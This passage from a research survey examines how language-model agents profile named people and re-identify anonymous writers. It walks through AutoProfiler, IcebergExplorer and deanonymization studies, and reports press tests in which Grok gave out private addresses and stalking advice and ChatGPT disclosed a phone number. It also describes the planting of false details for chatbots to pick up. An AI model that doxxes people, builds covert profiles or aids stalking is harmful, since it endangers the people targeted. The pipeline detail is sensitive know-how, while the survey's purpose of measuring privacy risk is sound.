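The 95.9 percent is the share of the named professors whose email address the agent found. The paper's abstract calls this figure a precision, which normally means the share of a system's answers that are right. The researchers also asked for each person's details five times and counted a success if at least one answer matched what was online. Someone who asks only once would get a correct answer less often, or at best equally often, and might not notice a wrong phone number.

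The tests on names give a better idea of precision. Without web access, Claude listed 1,384 professors, of whom 795 were real matches, a precision of 57 percent. Asked to name the students in 50 professors' laboratories, GPT-4o reached about 99 percent on both precision and recall when it could open web pages, but it mostly invented names without web access. Search excerpts alone were not enough either, because they often mixed the details of several people.

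Finding a professor's details cost about 2 cents and took 9 seconds on average. Kim and colleagues measured this with the version that received only excerpts, so their best results probably cost more.

Professors are also easy targets because they publish their contact details, often all on one page. The study therefore provides little evidence about people like Anna Bell, the fictional nurse, whose information is spread across several unrelated sites. It does show that a collector no longer needs a separate program for each site's layout. *Evaluating LLM-based Personal Information Extraction and Countermeasures* (2024) likewise reports that language models extracted personal details from web pages better than keyword and pattern-matching tools in almost every scenario.

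### AutoProfiler: four agents and one profile

In May 2025, Du, Li and colleagues presented AutoProfiler in *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*. The system collects a person's posts and turns them into a profile without human help. They found that giving a model all of someone's posts at once worked poorly, because most posts reveal nothing and some contradict each other. They therefore divided the work among four agents, modeling the structure on how police profile unknown offenders.

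When the Strategist requests more material, the Retriever fetches a batch of ten posts or comments. The Extractor looks for personal facts in the batch and records each one with its evidence and a confidence score from 1 to 5. If the evidence for a fact is unclear, it may suggest up to three values. The Summarizer adds the new facts to the profile, removes duplicates and tries to resolve contradictions. The Strategist then reads the updated profile and either requests another batch or stops.

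The Retriever and Extractor kept only what they needed for the current batch, while the other two agents kept the growing profile. This let the system process the histories of people with more than 1,500 comments. Unlike the 2023 test, it had no fixed list of facts to look for, so it could record anything from a person's height to a family trauma.

The researchers tested AutoProfiler on three sets of data, each of which answers a different question.

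The first came from 250 very active Reddit users, who averaged 857 posts and comments each. AutoProfiler, running on GPT-4, found about 86 facts per user. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 1,000 and judged every fact with a confidence score of 4 or 5 to be correct, but they had no independent record to compare them with. They also searched LinkedIn by hand for the ten users who seemed easiest to identify and found between one and five candidates for each. One Reddit user had a single match, based on location, occupation, education and gender. The person's age and language fitted too, but the researchers do not report that anyone confirmed the identity.

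The second set covered 220 Twitter users whose identities were known: the 100 most-followed individuals, 20 privacy researchers and 100 doctoral students. The researchers masked names, places and numbers in the tweets, had AutoProfiler write profiles, and asked GPT-4 to name the celebrities from those profiles. It correctly named 92 percent of them, compared with 72 percent when the Extractor worked alone. This is a weak test of the danger to ordinary people, because the researchers told GPT-4 that each target was a well-known figure, and its training data included text about such figures.

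The third set had 300 invented users with known answers, so it is the best one for comparing methods. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on it, along with the 2023 results for real Reddit users.

| Fact | 2023 method, real Reddit users | 2023 method, invented users | AutoProfiler, invented users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| Birthplace | 92.7% | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% | 79.2% | 89.6% |
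| Location | 86.2% | 80.0% | 88.1% |
| Age | 78.3% | 69.4% | 80.6% |
| Occupation | 71.6% | 73.9% | 95.4% |
| Education | 67.8% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Income | 62.5% | 66.7% | 75.6% |

Only the last two columns cover the same people. The gain between those columns is largest for occupation and smallest for sex, which the simpler method already guessed well. A later version of the study added GPT-5, which did even better on every fact and reached 97.5 percent on occupation.

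A profile took about 30 seconds and cost $0.59, compared with roughly an hour for a person, whose time the researchers priced at $30. The Extractor alone took 7 seconds and cost $0.23, so the other three agents more than doubled the cost. Full profiles of 10,000 people would cost $5,900.

AutoProfiler works better on people who write more. Du's team grouped their Reddit users by activity and searched LinkedIn for five people in each group. Those with fewer than 300 comments had 88 possible matches on average, while those with more than 800 had 10. The system also read only one website at a time and did not look for the person's real name.

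### From matching fields to reading

A broker's software compares fixed fields in files the broker already holds, whereas an agent chooses its sources as it goes, reads ordinary sentences, and infers from context whether two sources describe the same person.

A broker's software would reject a link between the running club's newsletter and Anna's entry in its file, because the newsletter doesn't give her birth date, postcode or house number. With the illustrative weights used earlier for her warranty card, her surname adds 9.9 points and the missing fields add nothing. The odds that a particular entry in a file of 250 million adults is hers are therefore about 1 to 263,000. Even if her first name made a match 500 times likelier, the odds would be only about 1 to 526.

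An agent can use the rest of the entry. It can connect "our nurse" to the professional licence, the new house on Alder Lane to the deed from the previous year, and the accident to the court case. A person could make the same connections, but no broker could afford to pay clerks to read every club newsletter in the country in case one mentioned a customer.

The two approaches do about equally well when records have good fields. Dasanaike (2026), in *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*, compared programs based on Fellegi and Sunter's theory with EnsembleLink, a new method that combines language models with spelling comparisons. The test included North Carolina voters who had moved house. Given only names and birth years, every method found nearly all of them in a file of a million voters. But the older programs found almost no matches between paragraphs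 of text about the same subject. They compare spelling, and by that measure "Robert" is nearly identical to "Roberta" but only half similar to "Bob".

EnsembleLink can match 1,000 records against a million in about ten minutes on one graphics processor, so brokers could use this kind of reading too. But when Dasanaike removed the true match for one voter in five and gave the programs no labelled examples for deciding when to reject a link, EnsembleLink was worse than the older programs at handling people who were not in the file. This matters for privacy because an agent looking for Anna faces the same problem whenever the only Anna Bell it finds is somebody else.

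### The cost: unknown error rates and merged people

Fellegi and Sunter's method lets an operator choose how many false links to accept. An agent that concludes the nurse and the home buyer are the same woman usually gives no error rate. It may also treat a weak clue like a strong one. The house purchase is a strong clue because few people called Anna Bell can have bought a house on Alder Lane recently. The accident is a weaker clue, since many people have accidents and the newsletter does not say that hers involved a car.

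A matching system is calibrated if its confidence agrees with its accuracy, so that about 60 percent of the links it makes with 60 percent confidence are right. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching*, trained a small language model to match products, songs, citations and companies. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by between 0.4 and 5.5 percentage points on average, and a simple correction reduced the gap by up to 24 percent. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) includes a similar step to decide which matches between online accounts to accept. Language models can therefore produce useful error rates, but the correction needs many pairs of records with known answers, which someone asking a chatbot about one nurse does not have. AutoProfiler's confidence scores would not help much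 either, since it gave more than 98 percent of its facts a 4 or 5.

Errors can also compound. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, asked language models whether a new record belonged to a French company, and varied only how many of that company's records the models could see. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly accepted 0.5 percent of records from companies with similar names when it saw one record, and 24.5 percent when it saw sixteen. It also found far more of the true matches with sixteen, so the longer profile mostly made it more likely to accept records, whether or not they matched.

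When Han and colleagues replaced one of four correct records in a company's profile with another company's, one open model became more likely to accept the other company's remaining records, with acceptance rising from 31 to 55 percent. If the same is true of people's records, adding another Anna Bell's bankruptcy to the nurse's profile would make it easier to add that woman's address. But adding records to a profile did not increase false matches in Czech and Bulgarian data, where a single record with a full address was usually enough to identify the company. The danger is therefore probably greatest for sources like the newsletter, which have few firm details.

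AutoProfiler was less affected by a different kind of contamination. Its accuracy dropped only slightly when the researchers replaced a tenth of each invented user's comments with other people's. But those comments came from random users and would often have clashed with the rest of the profile. Comments from another nurse of the same name and age would be much harder to notice.

Models have mixed up namesakes in tests for this error. Lee, Ye and Choi (2024), in *AmbigDocs*, gave models documents about different people or things with the same name and found that the models often merged the facts or gave ambiguous answers. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) used 500 shared names to produce biographies in which each statement was true but the statements belonged to different people. A reader who checked each sentence against a source could miss the error. Newer models may make it less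 often, but they face the same difficulty when it is unclear which person a source is about.

One safeguard is to check the name before collecting anything. *mimeo* (2026), a system that compiles a well-known expert's published work for use by AI agents, first runs a web search and asks a model whether the name is ambiguous. If it is, the program stops unless the user chooses a person. This works when a famous economist and a famous basketball coach share a name, but it would be less reliable for two nurses, one of whom hardly appears online.

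### Three routes to a personal fact

A model that states a personal fact may have memorised it from training data, retrieved it from a web page with a tool, or inferred it from other facts. One answer can combine all three routes, but each allows different remedies.

The best time to prevent memorisation is before training, when a developer can filter out personal data. Models tend to memorise text that appears many times, so removing duplicate copies should also help. After training, deleting the original page does not change the model. The developer has to alter or retrain it, or block the fact when it appears in an answer. Blocking exact copies is not enough because, as Staab and colleagues point out, models can often reproduce memorised text approximately. Memorisation is probably a small part of the risk to Anna, who rarely appears in print.

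Retrieved facts are easier to deal with at their source. If the running club deletes its newsletter, or a people-search site removes Anna's profile, an agent can no longer read that page, though it may find a copy elsewhere. Correcting a page also corrects what later searches find. Kim's team proposes that agents obey robots.txt, a file listing the pages that a website wants automated visitors not to open. A site could also show agents false contact details and reveal the real ones only after a visitor takes a deliberate step. But robots.txt is only a request, and false details would mislead an agent working for someone with a good reason to get in touch. A county recorder cannot use either remedy to hide a deed from the house's next buyer.

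Inferred facts are the hardest to remove because they may not be written down anywhere. Anna can't ask a website to delete the fact that her house is empty on Tuesday evenings, because it doesn't appear in any document. She could hide some of the clues, and Du and colleagues suggest that platforms let people restrict access to old posts and limit how many a program can fetch. But some inferences can be made from a name alone, and nobody can keep their name off a voter list or a deed. In Dasanaike's tests, Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash correctly inferred the race of 82.8 percent of a sample of Florida voters from their full names. The sample had equal numbers of White, Black, Hispanic and Asian voters, so always choosing the same group would have been right 25 percent of the time.

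Models can also refuse to make the inference, but those in the 2023 study rarely did, with refusal rates between zero and 10.7 percent depending on the developer. In the AutoProfiler tests, Gemini 1.5 flagged 8.4 percent of requests as unsafe, Claude 3 flagged 2.3 percent, and the other four models flagged none. Users could still get an answer to a flagged request. A strict refusal policy would not cover models that people run themselves. On the researchers' own computers, a Llama 3 model running AutoProfiler produced profiles that identified 86 percent of the Twitter celebrities, six percentage points below GPT-4.

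## 2026: How well agents identify and profile people in tests

In 2026 researchers moved on from systems like AutoProfiler, which read one website at a time, to agents that searched the open web. Some agents started with a name and built a profile. Others started with an account or interview with no name attached and tried to identify the person behind it, which is called re-identification.

### From a name to a profile

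In *Profiling for Pennies*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an agent called IcebergExplorer to measure how much a stranger could learn about someone. It starts with a full name and a workplace or university and repeats the same cycle up to five times.

The cycle is an agent's usual loop of searching and reading, with added checks. The model scores each search result for relevance, new information and the likely value of the linked page, then opens only the pages that score well. It keeps each page's pictures, links and passages about the person, and checks whether the page concerns the right person. If so, the model adds new facts to the profile, replaces outdated ones and deletes any that the page disproves. At the end of the cycle, it looks for conclusions that no single page contains.

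IcebergExplorer's identity check is its version of record linkage. The agent keeps any page that the model gives a confidence score of at least 0.6. This score is the model's own estimate, not a measured error rate. The model also compares each page with the profile so far, so one wrong fact could help other wrong facts pass, as happened when models matched records of French companies.

Chen and colleagues sort the results into three tiers. Direct information is stated explicitly, such as an email address. Inferred information follows from the context of one page, as when a complaint about a hook turn points to Melbourne. Mosaic information comes only from combining several pages, which Solove calls aggregation. An example is the conclusion that Anna Bell's house is empty on Tuesday evenings. The 60 people the researchers surveyed rated each tier as more invasive than the one before, but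 they disagreed widely about whether a stranger who profiles someone from public information invades that person's privacy at all.

The researchers first tried the agent on 30 scholars who had agreed to take part, picked at random from the first authors at a computer science conference. Three computer science doctoral students did the same job by hand, and the researchers checked the facts.

| | Facts per person | Facts correct | Pages per person | Time |
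|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 14.6 | 18 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 12.8 | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 11.9 | 5 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 13.9 | 14 minutes |
| Agent with Qwen3 Coder | 19 | 78% | 1.7 | 2 minutes |

The table supports a narrower claim than Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the agent surpasses human experts. The students found about as many pages as the agent did with its three better models, but they recorded roughly one fact per page, while the agent with GPT-4.1 recorded about seven. The agent gained its advantage by reading exhaustively and drawing inferences, though some of the difference may come from how finely each side divided what it read into separate facts. The students were not professional investigators, and they made no mistakes.

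At 79 percent accuracy, a GPT-4.1 profile of 101 facts contains about 21 errors. Accuracy varied by type of fact. About 96 percent of the accomplishments GPT-4.1 listed were correct, but only about half of the career history and a fifth of the personality traits and beliefs were. Gemini, the most accurate model overall, was correct on only 59 percent of basic identity facts such as age, sex and ethnicity.

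Repeating the cycle mainly produced more facts. GPT-4o's ordinary web version, with search and reasoning switched on, found about nine facts per person and got 92 percent of them right. The same model found 70 per person inside IcebergExplorer, with the same accuracy and in less than a minute more, although it refused nine of the 30 requests. Without web access, none of the chatbots got more than 7 percent of its facts right, so the profiles did not come from the models' memory. The researchers estimated that a Gemini profile cost less than $3.

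They then ran the agent, using GPT-4.1, on 30 volunteers of varied ages and occupations. It found about 68 facts per person in six minutes. The volunteers checked the results themselves and confirmed 92 percent of the facts but only 70 percent of the links. A link counted as correct only if it worked and concerned the right person, and the published figure does not separate dead links from links about someone else.

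Oddly, the same model did much better on the facts here than with the scholars. Part of the reason may be who did the checking, since a volunteer might accept a flattering guess about her own character that an outsider would reject for lack of evidence. The percentages are also less reliable than thousands of facts would suggest, because each test covered only 30 people, and if the agent follows the wrong namesake, many facts about that person will be wrong together.

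One volunteer's homepage linked to a social media account about hobbies. Weekday posts came from cafés near the volunteer's work in one city, weekend posts came from a second city, and some posts described meals at expensive restaurants. The agent inferred from these posts the volunteer's weekly journey between the cities, the location of the family home and a rough income. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was deeply shocked, because no single post contained any of these facts.

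The profiles were also useful for the kind of work that marketing brokers do. In 87 to 90 percent of votes, the volunteers preferred the jobs, products and headlines that a model suggested using their profiles to those it suggested without information about them.

All the volunteers said the information was out of their control. But the agent had listed its sources, and the researchers used those lists to help volunteers send erasure requests. Publishers then took down original pages and copies, so removal at the source can work when a person knows where the source is.

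### From an account to a name

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify people from their writing. Answers about truly anonymous people are hard to check, so they chose 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed names, links and other direct identifiers, then gave an agent with web search a summary of what each person had written.

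The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people, a recall of 67 percent. It gave 25 wrong names, so its precision, the share of the names it gave that were correct, was 90 percent. In the other cases it mostly declined to answer. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, or about $1.50 to $6 per correct name.

Results on Reddit depended on what people wrote about. Among 25 users of academic forums, the agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly. Among 36 people who had asked for comments on their résumés, it named only nine, with one mistake. After the researchers removed direct identifiers, many of these users' comments could have come from almost any software engineer.

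An agent that uses a commercial search engine is hard to study, because nobody outside can tell how much the engine contributes. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a separate system that works on a fixed set of accounts. They gave it 987 LinkedIn profiles and had it look for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News accounts, in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model turns each person's posts into a short biography.
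2. **Search.** The system converts every biography into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and picks the 100 accounts closest to each LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model reads those 100 and chooses the likeliest account or none. A stronger model then examines the chosen pair.
4. **Calibrate.** The system keeps only matches with a confidence score above a threshold, which the operator can raise to get fewer but more reliable matches.

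Only the reason stage is new, and the rest has a counterpart in older record linkage. The search stage serves the same purpose as blocking and has the same weakness, since the system loses any true match outside the closest 100. The threshold works like the upper threshold in Fellegi and Sunter's method.

The researchers compared the system with an older method that looks for shared attributes, such as employers, cities and programming languages. The older method was adapted from an attack on Netflix film ratings.

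| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search stage only | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| With reasoning, low effort | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| With reasoning, high effort | 54.2% | 45.1% |

At 99 percent precision, the older method found about one of the 987 people. The search stage alone found 43, and the full system found 445 while making four or five mistakes. The reason stage made so much difference because ranking by similarity works well for producing a shortlist but poorly for picking the right person from it. Letting the model reason for longer helped only when the operator would tolerate almost no errors, and brought no gain at 90 percent precision.

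Newcombe and his colleagues warned in 1959 that false links increase with the size of the file. Lermen and colleagues held precision at 90 percent, so recall fell instead as the file grew, from 68 percent with 1,000 accounts to 55 percent with 89,000. If their trend line held, recall would be about 45 percent with a million accounts and 27 percent with 100 million, but both sizes are far outside the range they tested.

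People who write more are easier to match. In a test on Reddit film forums, again at 90 percent precision, the system found 3 percent of users who had mentioned one film in both of the places it compared, and 48 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) reports a similar spread for chatbot conversations without names. A matching program linked at least one conversation to its author for 50 to 75 percent of people in a collection of coding sessions, but only about 10 percent in a general collection. The setting it used accepts a tenth of all false matches, which is far too loose for identifying anyone.

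### When the person may not be there

In the LinkedIn test, everyone the system looked for was somewhere in the file. A real searcher seldom knows that. Let π be the share of people who have a match in the file, r the share of those people whom the system finds, and w the share whom it matches to somebody else. Let f be the share of people without a match to whom it gives one anyway. Then:

precision = πr ÷ (πr + πw + (1 − π)f)

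Suppose a system correctly identifies half of the people in the file, mistakes 1 percent of them for someone else, and wrongly matches 1 percent of the people who are not in it. If everyone it searches for is in the file, its precision is 98 percent. Precision falls to 83 percent if one person in ten is in the file, and to 33 percent if one in a hundred is.

Lermen and colleagues report that their method works well even here. They split Reddit users' histories into an earlier and a later part and tried to match the two. They estimate that even if only one person in 10,000 had a match, the system could still find 9 percent of the matches at 90 percent precision. This estimate is fragile because, by the formula, it requires no more than about one false match per million people who have no match, and the researchers tested only about 5,000 such people. Even if they saw no false matches, the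 true rate could plausibly be as high as 600 per million, and precision would then be below 2 percent.

Their one test on people who were actually anonymous also gave a less certain result. Anthropic had published interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI after removing some identifying details. The researchers ran their agent on the 33 interviews in which the scientist discussed past research, and it named 11 people. They judged nine of the names correct and found that the other two conflicted with the interviews. The 82 percent precision is an informed judgment, because nobody had a list of the scientists' real identities to check against.

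Those 33 were also among the easiest interviews to trace, because a description of a research project can lead straight to a published paper. The full collection has 1,250 interviews, most of them with people in other kinds of work. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched all of them and verified 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026) counts 53, including some cases where the evidence led only to a small group, such as a paper's co-authors.

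### Newer models and harder searches

To get a reliable answer key, Wen and Li had a model write 822 artificial interviews about the jobs of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and linked to web pages about their work. The researchers tested models in 15 configurations, and the best five named the right person in 47 to 48 percent of the interviews. Two of those five used models that anyone can download and run without going through the developer.

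This test used much newer models than the profiling study. On a sample of 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, GPT-4.1 Mini from April 2025 named 42 percent of the people with web search, while GPT-5.6 Terra from July 2026 named 95 percent at its highest reasoning effort. The comparison is a little unfair because GPT-4.1 Mini was a small model even for its time, but it suggests the results for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 understate what agents can now do.

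Without web search, three of the downloadable models identified between 15 and 28 percent of the people from memory. When models did search, the main difficulty was finding a page with the right name on it. Even the most successful configuration did this in only 53 percent of the interviews. Once the name appeared in the results, the models answered correctly 91 percent of the time.

Searching works far worse when a text contains few facts about its author. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4.1 on news articles without bylines. When the agent used the web to list 20 possible authors, the list included the true author for 1.2 percent of the articles, and the complete procedure never picked the right one. When the agent was given a database of journalists and their earlier articles, its 20 candidates included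 the true author 78.1 percent of the time, but it ranked that person first for only 7.8 percent of the articles.

A newer model might narrow the gap, but a file compiled in advance clearly still helps. People-search sites publish such files, so an agent may do much better if it can open their pages.

An agent may also identify someone when the user has not asked it to. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) found in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* that agents sometimes linked data to people during ordinary analysis, and more often when asked to. They also tested agents on the Netflix ratings. In the version with the least information about each person, the agents recovered 79.2 percent of the identities, compared with 56.0 percent for an older matching method.

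Chen and colleagues and Wen and Li also tried several defences, and none of them reliably stopped every model.

### When an agent names the wrong person

Models that missed the right person in the *AgentDoxx* test often named someone else. Wen and Li looked at cases where the right name appeared in the search results but the model still chose wrongly. In 81.6 percent of these cases, the model named another specific person, who would then have been linked to an interview they never gave.

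Many of these errors could be filtered out using the models' confidence labels. The models could suggest several names per interview, and in the six strongest configurations with web search, only 18 to 45 percent of all the names were right. Among names labeled high or very high confidence, 89 to 97 percent were right. But the labels' reliability varied by model and by web access. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 97 percent of the time when its label was very high confidence, but only 44 percent of the time when it was high confidence. DeepSeek-V4 Flash's very-high-confidence names were right 99 percent of the time with web access and 55 percent without it.

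In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,243 failed attempts by eight models acting as search agents and identified the decision that caused each failure. The questions were difficult and factual, and only some were about people. In 11.3 percent of the failures, the agent attached a fact to the wrong target, for example by confusing two people with the same name. In 27.2 percent, it mishandled its list of candidates, for example by settling too early on one that fitted only the most striking clues. In 19.1 percent, it accepted an answer that conflicted with a condition in the question. These percentages are shares of failures, so they do not measure how often agents fail.

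Any of these mistakes could lead an agent to combine Anna Bell's records with those of a bankrupt namesake, for example if it dismissed a difference in age as a clerical error.

A longer search does not guarantee against this. After the decisive mistake, the agents in Liang and colleagues' collection made an average of 17 more tool calls, mostly searches and page visits, without recovering. Checking by a second model is also unreliable. The best checking system, which used GPT-5.5 and was told in advance that the answer was wrong, identified the exact faulty step in 45 percent of the failures.

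### Scholars, programmers and missing deeds

None of these experiments required an agent to link a deed, a court filing and a voter record. IcebergExplorer drew mainly on university and academic websites, LinkedIn, the programming site GitHub and social media. Half of the people it profiled were scholars, whose employers and publishers post their achievements. The Hacker News users had put their real identities on their accounts, and the people behind the artificial interviews had introduced themselves to strangers on Reddit. Research on agents for professional investigators has a similar gap, since few of the studies covered in *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) used real investigation data.

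An agent might do worse with public records. It would first have to get through county search forms, accounts and fees, and these tests did not measure whether it could. A deed index also gives a name, a date and an address, with little of the context that made reasoning so useful in the LinkedIn test.

But the records could make a profile more harmful. People surveyed by Chen and colleagues rated health and finances the most sensitive subjects, at 7 on a scale of 1 to 7. IcebergExplorer found almost nothing about either, but court files contain a lot about both. If an agent could open the file on Anna Bell's lawsuit, its profile of her might be much shorter than a profile of a scholar and still reveal more that she would want to keep from a stranger.

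## 2025–2026: What public chatbots disclose, and the rules their makers set

The agents in those tests were mostly research systems, built to find as much as they could. Companies that make public chatbots train them to refuse some requests about people and may also filter prompts and responses. Since late 2025, reporters and a privacy researcher have tested several of these chatbots by asking for home addresses and phone numbers, which the laboratory tests mostly left out.

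### Grok and the 33 names

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers questions on its own website and in public replies on the social network X. According to Wilkins, in *Grok Appears to Have Doxxed Dave Portnoy’s Home Address*, it appeared to give X users the home address of Portnoy, founder of the media company Barstool Sports, in December 2025, just after he posted a picture of his front lawn. Doxxing means publishing someone's address or other identifying details against their wishes.

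Portnoy is famous, so his address may have been unusually easy to find. Later that week, Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* described a test on people who are not public figures. Futurism, the technology news site that ran both stories, typed 33 names into the free web version of Grok, with prompts as short as a name and the word "address".

| What Grok gave | Names |
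|---|---|
| The person's current home address | 10 |
| A former home address | 7 |
| A correct work address | 4 |
| Addresses or other details of different people, often with similar names | about 12 |
| A flat refusal | 1 |

The rows add up to 34, so either one name is counted twice or Dupré's "dozen" is approximate. Grok gave a home address for about 29 of the names, and roughly a third of the time it was the right person's current one. The wrong answers could be dangerous too, because someone with a grudge might turn up at a namesake's door or frighten whoever moved in after the person left.

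Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses, and relatives' names and addresses that nobody had asked for. In two cases it produced two lists of people with their contact details and asked the tester to choose between them. AI companies commonly use such choices to learn which answers people like, so choosing the list with the right address might have provided feedback for the next model.

Much of this material came from people-search sites and similar databases. Sherman (2026) points out in *Dear Chatbots*, an analysis for EPIC, that Futurism's screenshots show a data broker cited as the source of at least some of the addresses. Retrieval, one of the three ways a fact can reach an answer (along with memory and inference), therefore explains part of the result. Dupré accepts that a determined person could have searched the same sites, but those sites are crowded and hard to read. Grok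 compared them with social media profiles, workplace pages and school records, work that searchers used to do themselves.

Even if the test's 33 names had been a random sample of Americans, the true rate of correct current addresses could plausibly be anywhere from 17 to 47 percent. Dupré does not explain how Futurism chose the names, and people whose addresses a reporter can check may differ from everyone else. Futurism also did not compare Grok with an ordinary search engine, so the test does not show how much Grok added.

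The OECD incident monitor's entry *Grok AI Chatbot Exposes Sensitive Personal Data of Individuals* (2025) classed the disclosures as harm that had already happened, not just a risk. The entry relies on news reports, so it is not a second test of Grok. Futurism's follow-up, Dupré's *Elon Musk’s Grok Is Providing Extremely Detailed and Creepy Instructions for Stalking*, reported that Grok would give advice on how to follow and approach a person.

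### Four refusals and a follow-up question

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all declined when Futurism gave them similar prompts. In January 2026 Sherman asked four chatbots a more general question: "can you provide me with someone's home address?" Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Meta AI all refused.

These refusals are weak evidence because the question did not name anyone, so even a chatbot with no safeguards would have had no address to give. The answers show how the products describe their own rules. Futurism's test is a better guide to what happens when a user types in a real name.

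Sherman then asked Gemini and ChatGPT where else he might find someone's home address. Both described the main kinds of public record and commercial service that contain addresses. Gemini named specific people-search sites straight away, while ChatGPT described them only in general terms until he asked for a list, when it named ten. Both added that using an address to stalk or harass someone is illegal.

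Sherman thinks companies should take more care here, since a chatbot can turn a vague wish to find someone into clear steps. He concedes that a search engine or a social media post could supply the same information. The case for refusing to explain public records in general is weaker than the case for refusing to give out an address, because a tenant needs such an explanation to find her landlord, and any textbook on investigative reporting contains one.

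His third complaint is about lobbying. AI companies argue that they should be free to collect anything publicly available on the web to train their models. He thinks this helps keep it legal for brokers to copy and sell public records, because the same argument covers both. He expects companies to improve their chatbots' refusals but not to give up this position, because their business depends on it.

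### The same request, five months later

In May 2026 the journalist Matt Novak asked five chatbots for his own phone number. *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (Novak, 2026) reports nearly the opposite of Futurism's result. Grok refused, even when he claimed it was a matter of life and death. ChatGPT gave him a number he had used for many years, with a warning that it could not tell whether the number still worked. It then gave him a former home address.

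Both apparently came from a PDF of a Freedom of Information Act request that Novak had sent to the Federal Trade Commission in 2016. When Novak asked for another number for himself in California, ChatGPT gave the number of a different Matt Novak near Los Angeles.

The other three products withheld the number but differed on other contact details. Perplexity, an AI search service, hid his email address but gave out his username on Signal, a messaging app. Gemini offered the email addresses he publishes. When he then typed in a phone number that he gives out freely and asked whose it was, Gemini named him, but the others would not. This kind of reverse search can matter as much as looking up a person's number, for example to someone who finds an unfamiliar number on a partner's phone.

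| Chatbot | Dupré, December 2025: addresses of named private people | Sherman, January 2026: an address, no name given | Novak, May 2026: his own phone number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Gave 10 of 33 correctly, refused once | Not tested | Refused |
| ChatGPT | Refused | Refused | Gave an old number |
| Gemini | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Claude | Refused | Refused | Refused |
| Perplexity | Not tested | Not tested | Refused |
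| Meta AI | Not tested | Refused | Not tested |

The table is not enough evidence to conclude that xAI tightened its rules and OpenAI loosened them. Novak is one person and a journalist, he asked mainly for a phone number where Futurism had asked for addresses, and chatbots may answer the same prompt differently from one day to the next. The three checks do establish that one refusal by one product is weak evidence of how another product, or the same product on another request, will respond.

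### Phone numbers attached to the wrong business

Another problem was that people began to receive calls meant for somebody else. *AI gave me your number* (Cuthbertson, 2026) opens with a person who, for more than a month, got calls from strangers who wanted legal advice or had locked themselves out of their homes. The callers all said they had found the number through Google's AI. Eileen Guo collected several such cases in *MIT Technology Review* on 13 May 2026. Novak recounts one of them, in which a software developer in Israel began to get customer-service calls because Gemini was giving out his number.

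According to Radar Digital's *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*, published on 22 November, a Spanish engineer received at least eight misdirected calls or messages in three months. Gemini Flash and ChatGPT had given his personal number to customers of pharmacies and other shops.

The callers in these cases reached the wrong person because the chatbot had attached one party's number to another party's name. It may have reproduced a number from its training data, taken one from the wrong part of a page or generated one that happened to be in use. It is hard to tell from outside which of these happened. Cuthbertson also reports that criminals exploit the problem through "poisoning", or planting false details where a chatbot will pick them up.

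Training a model to protect private people does little about this, because a request for a pharmacy's phone number is innocent. A better safeguard would be for the chatbot to give a number only when a page it has just opened lists that number for the business, and to show the user the page. This would still fail if someone had planted a false number on the page.

These stories show that the error happens but not how often, since people who receive no stray calls have nothing to report. A research group may eventually measure the rate. According to the University of Washington Security and Privacy Research Lab's *AI Chatbots Are Giving Out People’s Real Phone Numbers* (2026), the doctoral student Yael Eiger is working with Meira Gilbert and Anna-Maria Gueorguieva to study how people can use chatbots to find personal information about others. The lab described the work as ongoing when Guo's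 article came out.

### What the companies forbid their users to do

Every major AI company has a usage policy that customers accept when they open an account, and it can suspend customers who break the rules. The four largest American developers all mention privacy in their policies, but they word the rule differently.

OpenAI's policy of October 2025 comes closest to describing the harm of aggregation. It forbids users to aggregate, monitor, profile or distribute other people's private or sensitive information without their authorisation. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 bars people from collecting private information, such as non-public contact details, without permission. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits tracking or monitoring people without their consent, and using personal data without legally required consent. xAI's terms of service list "violating a person's privacy"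 among harmful uses, as Dupré notes.

Suppose the man with a grudge against the hospital asks for Anna Bell's address, which is in a public deed. Anthropic's example does not clearly cover this request, because an address in a public record is arguably not a "non-public" contact detail, although a separate ban on harassment would apply if he revealed his purpose. Looking her up once may not count as "tracking" under Google's rule. Under xAI's terms, the answer depends on what violates a person's privacy, and most American courts have held that a fact in an open record is no longer private. OpenAI's rule fits best if he asks for a full profile, but OpenAI would still have to decide whether facts from public records are private or sensitive when someone combines them.

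Such a policy works only if the company notices when someone breaks it. The man has no reason to mention his grudge, and his request looks much like thousands of others. Businesses such as Whitebridge AI, a Lithuanian company that sells AI-written reports on named people, also have strong reason to want a looser rule.

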